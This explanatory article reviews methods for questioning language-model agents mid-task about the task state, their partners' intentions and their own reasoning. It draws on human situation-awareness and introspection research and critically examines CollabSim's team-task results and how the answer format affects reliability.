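# Asking language-model agents what they believe about the task, their partners and their own reasoning

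## What is being asked, and where the method comes from

Researchers who study teams of language models sometimes stop the task after every action and ask each model how the task stands, what its partner is trying to do, and why it just acted as it did. They want to know what each model believes about the task as it works, because the finished task often doesn't reveal this. Both the questions and the debate over whether people can answer them come from psychology, where investigators have questioned pilots, shoppers and students this way for half a century.

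One turn of the Map Task shows how the questioning works. Anne Anderson and colleagues described this two-person exercise in 1991, and researchers now give it to pairs of language models. The guide has a map with landmarks and a route. The follower's map has the landmarks but no route, and the follower must reproduce the route from the guide's typed instructions. Suppose the guide tells the follower to go south as far as the stone wall. The follower draws a line that ends just west of the wall, but the route on the guide's map passes to the east. Before either moves again, the experimenter asks both the three questions.

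Both participants in this example are agents. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, an ordinary program that assembles the text the model reads, interprets the model's output, carries out the chosen action and starts the next round. The model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. The follower's context contains the rules, its own map written out as text, the guide's messages and a record of its earlier strokes. Beyond this context, the follower has only what the model retained from training.

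An action is a move that the task allows, such as sending a message, drawing or erasing. With a probe question, we ask the agent what it believes about the task, its partners or its own reasoning. The agent's answer, called its report, changes nothing on the map.

The task state is the set of facts about the task at that moment, such as where the line ends, which landmarks it has passed, and how many steps remain. The program that runs the map records many of these facts, so an experimenter can mark the follower's answer right or wrong.

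Partner intent is what the other participant is trying to bring about, which is different from the partner's next action. For example, a follower may correctly predict that the guide will send another message without knowing that the guide wants the line moved.

An agent's "own reasoning" means its reasons for what it did, which are easy to confuse with its plans. A follower that says "Next I'll draw east" is stating a plan, which can be checked against its next stroke. Later strokes can't show whether a reason is true, such as "I stopped there because the message mentioned the wall."

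People can sort their own actions under nearly the same headings. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs of participants did the Map Task and then labelled each of their 2,987 actions. The labels for their own reasoning included carrying out an agreed plan, confirming with the partner, repairing a mistake and exploring independently. Those for partner intent ranged from "understood and aligned" to "no clear signal". In an average session, participants marked fewer than 4% of actions as moments of misunderstanding or misalignment. The third heading was the team's goal and whether it was clear. This differs slightly from the task state, because a follower can know that the job is to copy a route and still be wrong about where the line has got to.

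### Why the outcome is not enough

Say the finished drawing is wrong, and the line passes west of the wall. At least three different failures would produce that same drawing:

- The follower had a false picture of the task. It placed the end of its line east of the wall.
- The follower knew where its line was but misread the guide, taking "as far as the stone wall" to mean that either side would do.
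- The follower had both of these right and chose badly, for instance by carrying on along the wrong side to save the steps that erasing would cost.

These failures need different remedies. A clearer view of the canvas would help with the false picture, and a habit of asking for confirmation would help with the misreading, but neither would do much about the bad choice. Benchmarks that score only the finished task can't distinguish such failures. This is the main reason Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give for questioning agents after every action in *CollabSim*, a framework for experiments on agent teams.

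An experimenter can learn some of what the follower believes by reading the message log. But the follower writes its messages to get the drawing done, and a follower that has misread the guide has no reason to mention it.

### Four things that can disagree

"What the agent believes" is a slippery phrase, because several different kinds of evidence bear on it and they don't always agree. In the example, an experimenter could look at any of these:

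- What is true in the environment. The line ends in a particular grid cell west of the wall, and the program that runs the map has that cell on file.
- What the model's activations encode. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads its context. If a researcher can train a small classifier to recover the line's position from those numbers, then they encode the position, whether or not it ever comes out in words.
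- What the agent says. The follower might answer that its line is on the route.
- What the agent does. It draws on, erases, or asks the guide for help.

The simplest disagreement is an honest mistake, where the follower is wrong about the line's position, reports that position, and draws accordingly. Its belief, report and behaviour then agree with each other but not with the environment. In a stranger case, the activations encode the western cell correctly, but the answer just repeats the guide's last message. That report is wrong about the map and also misrepresents what the follower has encoded. The follower might also answer that all is well and then erase its line, which fits a belief it didn't report. Encoded information may also go unused, since the line's position could be recoverable from the activations without influencing the next stroke.

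So a right or wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the agent was working from an accurate picture of the task, its partner and itself. Researchers often call this picture a mental model. Applying the term to agents is a convenience and doesn't imply that they are conscious.

Two properties of a measurement matter here, and they are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently the same question gets the same answer in the same situation. Suppose ten copies of the follower are asked at the same moment, "which side of the wall does your line end on?" If nine answer "west", the question is fairly reliable. If five answer "west" and five "east", a single answer is about as informative as a coin toss.

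Validity is the extent to which a report measures what the researcher thinks it measures. Suppose all ten copies answer "east", and ten more still answer "east" when the experimenter shows them a canvas with the line somewhere else. The answers are perfectly reliable, but they don't measure the follower's picture of the canvas. They may instead reflect the wording of the guide's message. Reliability is much easier to establish than validity, because the researcher only has to repeat the question and count the answers. A study can therefore be highly reliable without being valid.

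### The human precursors

The idea that partners need similar mental models comes from research on human teams. The standard reference is the chapter *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993), which proposed that people with similar models can coordinate without telling each other everything. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) give the examples of medical and military teams, whose members depend on one another under time pressure and have to anticipate what a colleague will need.

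Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) tested the idea in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*. In their study, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately filled in a grid of paired comparisons, and an algorithm turned the grids into networks and measured how well the partners' networks matched. The experimenters measured models of the task separately from models of the team, a split roughly like the later one between task state and partner intent. Closer matches of both kinds were correlated with better teamwork and performance afterwards. The algorithm measured only similarity, so partners who shared the same mistake could also match closely.

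Two people can also give matching answers without having reached a mutual understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. People add to it by grounding, which means working towards a shared belief that the listener has understood the speaker well enough "for current purposes". In one of their examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies "have a car?". On Clark and Brennan's account, he has uttered the question but hasn't yet succeeded in asking it. He succeeds only after he confirms the question and her answer shows that she has understood it.

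In the map example, the guide and follower might both tell the experimenter, in the same words, that the line has reached the stone wall, while neither has any evidence of what the other thinks. Their reports would agree, but they would have no common ground on the point. The phrase "for current purposes" also matters, because "near the wall" may be precise enough in open country but useless where the route bends around the wall.

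The method of stopping someone in the middle of a task, asking questions and marking the answers against the facts comes from aviation. Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique in the late 1980s for fighter pilots in simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot what is out there, what it means and what will happen next. The simulator's records supply most of the correct answers, and an expert observer judges the rest. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. They found the most extensive evidence of validity for this kind of questioning, especially Endsley's version, and recommend it as current best practice despite concerns about its usability. But the technique depends on having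 a record to mark answers against, and a simulator doesn't record a pilot's reasons for acting.

The human evidence is much less encouraging for questions about why people made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a supposed consumer survey and asked which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everybody denied that it had played any part when asked about it directly.

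Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for the cause of their behaviour report what would plausibly cause such behaviour, rather than recalling the actual cause. Another of their experiments supports this better than the stocking experiment does. Students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without certain descriptive passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet most of the students who had read them said that the passages had affected the impact, and students who hadn't read them predicted almost exactly the same pattern of effects. The readers may therefore not have been drawing on any private knowledge of their own reactions.

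Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that shoppers in the stocking study may have denied the influence of position because admitting it would look foolish. They also concede that their experiments don't rule out that people could report such causes accurately in some conditions, for example if someone had coached them in what to attend to and interrupted them at the moment of choosing.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) took the opposite view, that people can report what they are attending to, and that asking them to think aloud while working elicits such reports. Bad reports result when the experimenter asks about something the person never attended to and so has to infer. They also treat some answers as stronger evidence than others, even when the answers look equally good. If someone who has solved a puzzle agrees that she used subgoals, her answer is weak evidence, because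 she could agree without remembering anything. If she names the subgoals, and they fit both the puzzle and the other evidence of how she solved it, her answer is hard to explain unless she remembered them.

The two positions are closer than their titles make them sound. Both predict that people will answer poorly when the real cause was something they never noticed. They differ mainly on how much people can report accurately when asked other kinds of questions.

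### What carries over to language models

An experimenter can question a copy of an agent and leave the original undisturbed, which none of these psychologists could do with a person. The follower's situation consists of text, so the harness can save that text, put a question to a copy and discard the copy, while the original goes on drawing without seeing the question. Questioning a person can change what they think or do afterwards. A pilot who has just answered a question about fuel has fuel on his mind, and economists who ask players in a game for their beliefs face the same worry. Fading memory is also less of a problem with an agent, provided the relevant part of the context is still there when the question is asked. A second copy can answer the same question, or a different one, from an identical starting point, but even answers to the same question may differ because models usually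 choose their words partly at random.

An agent's answer may not be good evidence of why it acted. Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports rests on a theory of human short-term memory, and there is no obvious reason why it should hold for a language model. Models learn to write from text by people, who often explain why they did things. A follower that answers "I stopped at the wall because I wanted to check before going on" may be describing what produced the stroke, or it may be writing what a person in its position would be likely to write. Nisbett and Wilson suspected their shoppers of falling back on a plausible answer. There is more reason to suspect this of a language model, because training rewards it for producing likely text.

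How much this matters depends on the subject of the question. Answers about the task state can be checked against the environment. A follower that answers "west" when the line is west is correct, even if it borrowed the phrasing. Checking answers about reasons takes an experiment roughly like the one Nisbett and Wilson ran with the novel. The experimenter changes one thing, such as a phrase in the guide's message, sees whether the follower's next stroke changes, and compares that with the reason the follower gives. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of different readers, but an experimenter with copies of an agent can run the comparison on the same agent at the same moment.

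## A complete example: questioning agents in four team tasks

In CollabSim, agents go through four classic experiments on human teamwork, and each agent answers questions after every action. Chen and colleagues built it to vary working conditions, such as how much the agents may say to one another, and to record what the agents report as those conditions change. The appendices include the rules, instructions and questions, so a reader can follow a run almost step by step.

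### One turn

A program called the controller runs the task. For the follower in the Map Task, one turn goes like this:

1. The controller writes the follower's observation. It combines facts that are public under the rules of the experiment with facts that only the follower may see, such as its own map.
2. The follower picks an action. It can send a message, draw, erase, undo its last edit, clear the whole route or do nothing.
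3. The controller checks the action. A diagonal stroke fails, because routes may only run up, down, left or right, and so does a stroke through a blocked landmark.
4. If the action is valid, the controller applies it and updates the task state.
5. Before the next turn, the controller asks the follower three questions and saves the answers alongside the observation and the action.

*Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier platform with the same kind of controller. When an agent on that platform attempts an invalid action, the controller returns an error message and asks for another action. CollabSim's instructions likewise tell the follower to use the error to revise a rejected stroke rather than try the same stroke again.

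The timing affects how to read an answer. The controller writes the next observation only at the start of the next turn, so a follower that answers before then may be relying on its old view of the canvas and the stroke it has just requested.

In Shape Factory, the controller instead prompts all the agents every 10 seconds for 15 minutes, so each agent has 90 turns and gives up to 270 answers.

### The tasks and the teams

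In Shape Factory, each agent has a specialty shape that it can make for $15 instead of $40, but its orders are only for other shapes. It earns $60 for each order it completes, so it has good reason to trade, and it negotiates prices by message. Two agents share each specialty, so every seller has a competitor.

DayTrader is a social dilemma, in which each member gains by holding back but the group does best if everyone contributes. Over 30 rounds, agents choose between investing privately and paying into a group pot. They can talk after every fifth round.

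In Hidden Profile, three agents vote on the best candidate for a job, discuss the choice, and vote again. The evidence that all three hold favours the wrong candidate. In the version that Yao and colleagues describe, an airline is hiring a pilot. Candidate C has seven advantages and three disadvantages, while each rival has four advantages and six disadvantages, but C's advantages are spread across the group. CollabSim's private clues, which include tolerance of stress and the atmosphere among the crew, fit the same scenario. People also find this kind of task hard. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already had than on facts that only one member knew.

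The Map Task is the one from the previous section, with a limit of 120 steps. The guide must describe the route by its landmarks and may not mention grid coordinates.

Chen and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

| Task | Baseline team | Restricted messages | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape Factory | 6 agents | One message per minute | 8 or 10 agents; a dashboard of everyone's money and orders |
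| DayTrader | 3 agents | Five actions between messages | 6 or 9 agents |
| Hidden Profile | 3 agents | 15 words per message | None |
| Map Task | Guide and follower | 6 words per message | Guide sees the drawing |

Including the baselines, there were 14 settings. The researchers ran each one with four models: two that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Meta's Llama 4, and two proprietary ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. All the agents in a team used the same model.

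They also compared two agent designs. A persona-based agent gets a short description of an invented person, including age, education, occupation and a high or low level of each of five personality traits. A theory-informed agent gets advice drawn from research on human teams, including work by Clark and Brennan and by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues. It is told to confirm what both sides have understood before moving on, state the goal explicitly, keep track of who knows what, and ask rather than guess. Two designs, four models and 14 settings give 112 combinations.

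The advice overlaps with the questions. An agent told to keep stating its understanding of the goal has in effect practiced answering an experimenter's questions about it. If its answers look better than a persona-based agent's, some of the improvement may come from that practice rather than from better teamwork.

### Three questions and two numbers

Each question opens with "At this moment". In Shape Factory and DayTrader, the question about the task then continues:

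- "how do you assess the current situation?"

The question about partner intent is:

- "what do you think the other participants are trying to do?"

And the question about the agent itself is:

- "what do you plan to do?"

For Hidden Profile and the Map Task, the researchers reworded the question about the task to ask what the agent thinks it and its partners are trying to do. This is closer to asking about the shared goal than about how far the line has been drawn. In all four tasks, the question about the agent itself asks for its plan. For *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen and colleagues instead asked human pairs what had driven the action just taken.

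Chen and colleagues derive two measures from the questioning. One is the agent's self-reported confidence, which they describe as its certainty that the team shares an understanding of the task. The reported averages range from 0.77 to 0.99, and confidence generally rises during a session.

The other is inter-agent similarity. A language model called SBERT turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

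cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. A team of three has three pairs of agents to compare, and a team of nine has 36.

Averaged over all models, designs and conditions, the scores were:

| Question about | Map Task | Shape Factory | Hidden Profile | DayTrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task state | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
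| Partner intent | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.889 |
| Own plan | 0.764 | 0.868 | 0.889 | 0.902 |

Partner intent has the lowest score in every task except the Map Task, where the agents' own plans differ most. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents agree more readily about a situation they can all observe than about what their partners want. They point out that the gap between the scores for task state and partner intent is only 0.004 in DayTrader, where agents have little to hide, and above 0.05 in Hidden Profile and the Map Task, where each agent holds private information.

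Part of this has a simpler explanation. Suppose the guide says its partner is trying to draw the stretch past the wall, and the follower says its partner is trying to explain how to get round the wall. Both are right, and their answers differ because each is describing the other. Their plans should differ too, since the guide can only send messages and the follower has to draw. A perfectly coordinated pair would therefore score below 1 on both questions. Larger teams have a milder form of the same problem, because in a team of three, A describes B and C while B describes A and C.

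The high overall level is also hard to interpret. Agents that run on the same model and answer the same question about the same task will probably phrase their answers alike whatever they believe. People's wording varies much more. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen and colleagues used SBERT to compare what participants said during the Map Task with the explanations they gave afterwards. The average cosine similarity was 0.43 with the person's own explanations and 0.33 with other people's from the same stage of the task. Those were spoken answers to somewhat different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it's a reason not to read 0.8 as strong agreement.

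Chen and colleagues argue that the similarity scores reflect more than shared phrasing, because the scores are lower on tasks that demand more coordination. This is some evidence, but there are only four tasks, and they also differ in how much there is to say about them. In DayTrader, an agent that has mentioned private investment and the group pot has covered most of the situation. It would help to know how similar the answers are between agents in unrelated sessions of the same task, since those agents have the same model and rules but don't interact.

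### DayTrader with nine agents

The DayTrader results offer the clearest comparison between what agents reported and what they did. To interpret them, one needs the payoffs.

An agent that invests a dollar privately gets two dollars back. A dollar put in the group pot becomes three dollars, which the game divides equally among all *n* agents, including those who contributed nothing. The contributor therefore gets back 3/*n* dollars from its own contribution, which is one dollar in a team of three and about 33 cents in a team of nine. But if every agent contributes a dollar, each gets three dollars back, whatever the size of the team.

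Suppose nine agents each have $100 to invest. If all nine use the pot, each receives $300. If one invests privately instead, it receives $467 ($200 from that investment and $267 from the pot), while the other eight receive $267 each. From the second round on, each round's top earner also gets a $90 bonus, which makes investing privately even more attractive. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own balance.

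Here are the theory-informed teams. Cooperation is the share of investments that went into the pot:

| Model | Cooperation, 3 agents | Cooperation, 9 agents | Confidence, 3 agents | Confidence, 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 82.9% | 13.2% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.6 | 56.8% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 83.1% | 64.3% | 0.81 | 0.86 |

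Cooperation is lower with nine agents than with three for all four models. Among persona-based agents, Qwen and Claude never used the pot in the three-agent baseline, so their cooperation could not fall. Chen and colleagues describe rising confidence and falling cooperation as a gap between what agents report about their collaboration and what they do.

However, the rise in confidence is tiny. Llama's confidence didn't change, and Qwen's and GPT-5.5's rose by 0.01, the smallest difference that two decimal places can show. Only Claude's rose noticeably, by 0.05, and Claude's team kept up most of its cooperation. So for Llama and Qwen, the two cases where cooperation collapsed, it would be more accurate to say that confidence didn't fall.

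Even that need not be a contradiction. An agent can be sure that it understands its partners, be right, and still decline to cooperate with them. In the log of one failed run, an agent noted that the others had "explicitly confirmed" that they were putting individual investments first, because they considered the guaranteed doubling "too reliable to risk on the group pot". The agents had communicated well and agreed to keep their money out of the pot.

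The similarity scores fit this account. As DayTrader teams grew, their answers became more alike. After inspecting the logs, Chen and colleagues attributed this to shared defection, with agents converging on private investment so that nobody could exploit them. In Shape Factory, larger teams gave less similar answers, which the researchers attributed to each agent having more partners and trades to follow. Rising similarity can therefore accompany a breakdown of cooperation, which someone who saw only the scores might mistake for better teamwork.

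The fall in cooperation also doesn't show that nine agents understood one another less well than three, because contributing cost more in the larger team. Each agent got back 33 cents of every dollar it contributed, compared with a full dollar in the team of three. An experimenter could remove that difference by multiplying the nine-agent pot by nine instead of three, though this would also make full cooperation more profitable.

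### Gaps in the published details

Chen and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each combination, but their results suggest they ran each one once. Every accuracy score in Hidden Profile is 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100%, the only values that three votes can produce. Averages over several runs would probably have included values in between, such as 44.4%. Similarly, the share of agents that completed all their orders in Shape Factory is always a multiple of 1/6 for teams of six, 1/8 for teams of eight and 1/10 for teams of ten.

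If there was only one run each, Llama's fall from 82.9% to 13.2% compares one team of three with one team of nine. Likewise, theory-informed advice appears to cut GPT-5.5's accuracy in Hidden Profile from 100% to 0% under restricted messages, but this compares only three votes on each side, from agents that had been talking to one another. Claude's cooperation in DayTrader was 83.8% with six agents, slightly above its baseline, so the evidence for its decline comes only from the nine-agent result.

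Some of the wealth figures are also hard to reconcile with the rules. The DayTrader settings list a $100 maximum, apparently for each investment. Under that limit, nine agents that put $100 into the pot every round would each finish with $6,490, made up of their initial $200, $6,000 in gains and $290 in shared bonuses. No strategy could give the team a higher average. Yet the reported average for the theory-informed Claude team is $15,005. Either the limit was different or some other part of the game didn't work as described.

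The source of the confidence scores is unclear too. None of the three questions asks for a number, and neither do the task instructions in the appendices. The scores are labelled as confidence in "grounding" in three of the tasks, but as confidence in "situation awareness" in the Map Task. The wording matters because an agent may be sure of the rules and of where its line ends, but quite unsure what its partner wants. Anyone reusing the measure would have to find out what the agents were asked to rate.

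It is also unclear whether an agent's answers stay in its context. Chen and colleagues write that the controller logs them for later analysis, but it could do so whether or not they stay. If they do, an agent that has just written "I plan to invest privately" reads that sentence before its next investment, so the questioning can affect how it does the task.

The main text and the appendix describe the baseline differently. In the main text, the guide in the baseline Map Task can watch the follower draw, but in the appendix it gets only messages, and seeing the drawing is a separate condition. The descriptions of the dashboard in Shape Factory conflict in the same way. The results fit the appendix, because they list visibility separately from the baseline and the scores differ sharply. Persona-based GPT-5.5 pairs reproduced the route with an accuracy of 0.52 in the baseline and 0.98 when the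 guide could see the drawing. It is unclear whether so large a benefit would hold in repeated runs. The human pairs whom Chen and colleagues studied scored 0.67 without a view of the drawing and 0.65 with one.

All four models now have successors, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a repeat of CollabSim's questioning on newer ones. Researchers have tried related tasks. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026) covers two staffing decisions with six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Each model faces eight versions of each decision under three message conditions, with five repeats of each combination, for 720 runs per decision. Similar repetition of CollabSim's tasks would settle whether its differences are more than chance. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses 120 generated hidden-profile tasks and models that include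 GPT-5.6 Luna. It distinguishes an agent's private answer from the public answer that its neighbours see.

Stronger models would not necessarily do better. *Consilience* describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks on which Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models in 2025. Teams often agreed on the wrong answer even when their members together held all the facts they needed, and neither a model's size nor its general reasoning ability reliably predicted which teams would succeed.

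## Writing the questions and checking that the answers are stable

Anyone who reuses CollabSim's questions should reword some of them. The Map Task versions ask for a shared goal and a plan, and a follower could answer both correctly without knowing where its line ends or why it drew its last stroke.

The questions also overlap. In the Map Task, Chen and colleagues ask what "you and your partner" are trying to do, and then what "your partner" is trying to do. A follower that answers the first question fully has already answered the second. "Trying to do" is ambiguous, since it could mean the guide's aim or just its next message.

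### One question for each thing

Here is one way to separate the questions, worded for the follower:

| What the experimenter wants to know | Question | What to check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Task state | On which side of the stone wall does your line end? | The program's record of the canvas |
| Shared goal | What must you and the guide have produced by the end? | The rules of the task |
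| Partner's aim | On which side of the wall does the guide want your line to pass? | The guide's map and the guide's own answer |
| Partner's next action | Will the guide send a message on its next turn, or do nothing? | The guide's next turn |
| Own plan | Which action will you take on your next turn? | The follower's next turn |
| Own reason | Why did you end your last stroke where you did? | An experiment that changes the supposed reason |
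| Partner's belief about the agent | On which side of the wall does the guide think your line ends? | The guide's answer to a question about the follower's line |

The question about the partner's belief is easy to leave out. Suppose the follower's line is west of the wall, but the guide can't see the canvas and assumes the line is east of it, as intended. The right answer about the guide's belief is then "east". A follower that answers "west" about its line and "east" about the guide's belief knows that it has made a mistake and that the guide hasn't noticed, and it needs to know both to decide whether to speak up.

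Researchers on negotiation draw some of the same distinctions using beliefs, desires and intentions. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, studied agents in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. Some agents had to reason about their own beliefs, desires and intentions, some about the other player's, and some about both. This scheme separates what a partner wants (its desire) from what it will do next (its intention).

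But studies can use the same label for different things. In a number-guessing experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agents also report a "belief" for every player, which in that study means a forecast of the group's average guess in the coming round. Someone comparing results across studies has to compare the questions as well as the labels.

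Questions about the present also need to be separate from questions about the future, because someone can answer one kind correctly and the other incorrectly. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), experimenters questioned human operators much as Endsley did, with six yes-or-no questions for each of the three parts. An operator might have to say whether a pump was on, or whether a tank would fall below its lower limit within 30 seconds.

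Two smaller faults can spoil an otherwise clear question. The first is not specifying the moment. "Where does your line end?" could refer to the canvas the follower last saw or the canvas as it should look after the latest stroke. The second is suggesting the answer. If the experimenter asks "Did you stop because of the wall?", the follower can simply agree, like Ericsson and Simon's puzzle-solver.

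### Choosing an answer format

With free text, the agent can mention something the experimenter never thought of, and the question gives few hints about the answer. But a person or another model has to decide whether each answer is right, which is hard when the answer is as vague as "I'm following the guide's directions", since that fits almost any canvas.

Fixed options are easy for a program to mark, and the experimenter knows how often a guess would be right. But the options also show the agent what matters. A follower that hasn't considered which side of the wall it is on will learn from "east or west?" that the side is important, and may work out the answer only then. The answer then shows what the follower can infer when prompted, which may be more than it used when it drew the line.

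Adding an "uncertain" option reduces forced guesses, but it can also reduce correct answers. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests belief revision by having models read short stories and predict whether a sensory cue would change a belief. With the original wording, adding the option cut mistaken predictions of change on the harder misleading cues from 41.7% to 35.0%. It also cut correct predictions of change, on cues that should change the belief, from 76.7% to 59.2%. The drop in correct predictions was larger than the drop in mistaken ones, though there were only 90 items and each model answered once per condition.

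Probabilities carry more information than a choice between two options. A follower that puts the chance of being on the right side at 0.55 is less certain than one that puts it at 0.95, and an experimenter can later check whether claims made at 0.95 come true about 95% of the time. However, models tend to give probabilities at the ends of the scale. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) compared asking for one probability with asking for five candidate probabilities, each with a weight. Across 15 model configurations, asking for five and averaging them cut the share of answers at the ends of the scale by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. In some configurations, the averaged answers also responded less to new evidence, by as much as 13.7 points.

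Words such as "unlikely" avoid false precision, but their meaning can shift. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models assigned a higher number to the same expression when it accompanied a statement they believed. Two followers that both say "probably" may therefore mean different probabilities.

A structured record combines several answer formats. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), poker-playing agents complete one before every action. The agent writes a short rationale, commits to an action, picks tags that describe its view of the decision, and points to the evidence it relied on. It also keeps a profile of each opponent, with scores on a fixed list of traits, a summary of the opponent's style, and a reason for each update. A program can check such a record for missing entries, compare it with the hand, and track a trait score through the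 game.

The form also influences how the agent plays. TriEx gives the agent figures such as pot odds (the price of staying in relative to the pot) and asks it to cite evidence from them or from its profiles. An agent that would otherwise have ignored the odds then has a reason to consider them. The profiles go back into the agent's input at each decision, so they affect its play as well as measure its beliefs.

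Researchers can't assume the formats are interchangeable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured confidence on the same questions as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. They had decided in advance that correlations of at least 0.60 would count as agreement. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices.

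In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. An agent with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive whenever *p* is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer. Yet when the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they passed 26.8% of the time.

The five models tested were small ones from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with at most 7 billion parameters, and one had not been trained to follow instructions. About 87% of the numerical answers were 90 or above, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. Larger models may well do better, but an experimenter who wants to replace one question format with another should first try both on the same cases.

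### One patient, three formats

The closest test of answer formats in a multi-agent task is in *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which simulates the medical care of a seven-year-old girl who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. The doctors are all copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, instructed to act as a paediatrician, neurologist, psychiatrist or rheumatologist. The girl sees them one at a time, and another agent, such as her parent, discusses the case with each. The doctors write in a shared medical record, and a separate agent holds test results that it releases only if a doctor orders the test.

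The case turns on a real medical controversy. Some doctors believe that a streptococcal infection can trigger such symptoms, a proposed condition called PANDAS, while others doubt it. PANS is a broader diagnosis based on the sudden onset of symptoms, which may have various triggers. After each encounter, Moore and colleagues privately asked the doctor what it believed, and kept the answer out of the medical record. They used three formats:

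- The doctor states whether it is sceptical, neutral or convinced that an infection triggered the illness, and justifies its view.
- The doctor lists the likeliest diagnoses and picks one.
- The doctor ranks the diagnoses and then states its view on the infection.

The paediatrician gave these answers:

| After encounter | View only | Diagnoses only | Diagnoses, then view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Viral pharyngitis | Sceptical |
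| 2 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | PANDAS | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | PANDAS | Believes |

Moore and colleagues conclude that asking the agent for its view keeps it in character as a cautious paediatrician, while asking it for diagnoses leads it to reason like a detective, which they call "Sherlock mode". They recommend asking for both to reveal where the answers disagree.

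The middle column is hard to compare with the others because it records a diagnosis rather than a view on the infection. PANS need not involve an infection. Even PANDAS could be the most likely diagnosis on a list of ten and still have a probability well below half, so a doctor could name it and remain sceptical without contradiction. The two columns that do record a view agree until the last encounter, where the paediatrician's answer is "neutral" in one and "believes" in the other. This is the only answer where changing the format alone changed the paediatrician's stated view.

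The shift still matters because it is as large as the effect of new information. In a separate run with the simple question about the infection, Moore and colleagues gave the agents a bulletin saying that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised infection-triggered cases as a research focus. The paediatrician agent in that run also ended at "believes". You can't tell from the final answers alone whether the agent had read a bulletin or written a list of diagnoses first.

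However, Moore and colleagues write that the paediatrician in Sherlock mode also acted on its earlier diagnosis, which a private question shouldn't cause. Either the questioning affected the care, or the runs differed in some other way. Moore and colleagues report only one sequence of answers per format, so chance could also explain the final difference.

Their other main experiment changed the order of the doctors. They ran all six orders of the neurologist, psychiatrist and rheumatologist three times each. The paediatrician saw the girl at the start, between specialists and at the end, and each run had 16 encounters. They converted each doctor's view into a score from 0 to 10 for belief in an infectious trigger.

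Scores generally rose as the encounters went on. Rheumatologists began with the highest scores and neurologists with the lowest. The paediatrician's scores rose significantly on the first visit after a rheumatologist, but not on the first visit after a neurologist or psychiatrist. Paediatricians who had seen notes from the neurologist and psychiatrist but not from a rheumatologist scored lower. Rheumatologists believed more strongly if the girl had seen the neurologist before the psychiatrist than the other way round.

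This may not be purely an effect of order. Test results appear only after someone requests the test, so a different order can also change the evidence the next doctor sees. All 18 runs also concern one invented patient and one model. The statistical tests suggest that the differences within this case weren't due to chance, but they can't show whether another case would produce them.

### Checking reliability

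Before drawing conclusions from an agent's answer, an experimenter can check how much the answer depends on the question's wording. The experimenter first saves the agent's context at, say, 40 moments from different Map Task sessions, some easy and some confusing, and then puts each question to a fresh copy of the agent.

1. Repeat the question in exactly the same words, several times per context.
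2. Reword it without changing its meaning.
3. Reorder the options, so that "east or west" becomes "west or east", and change any letters attached to them.
4. Change the framing, for instance by presenting the question as a routine status update in one version and as a test in another.

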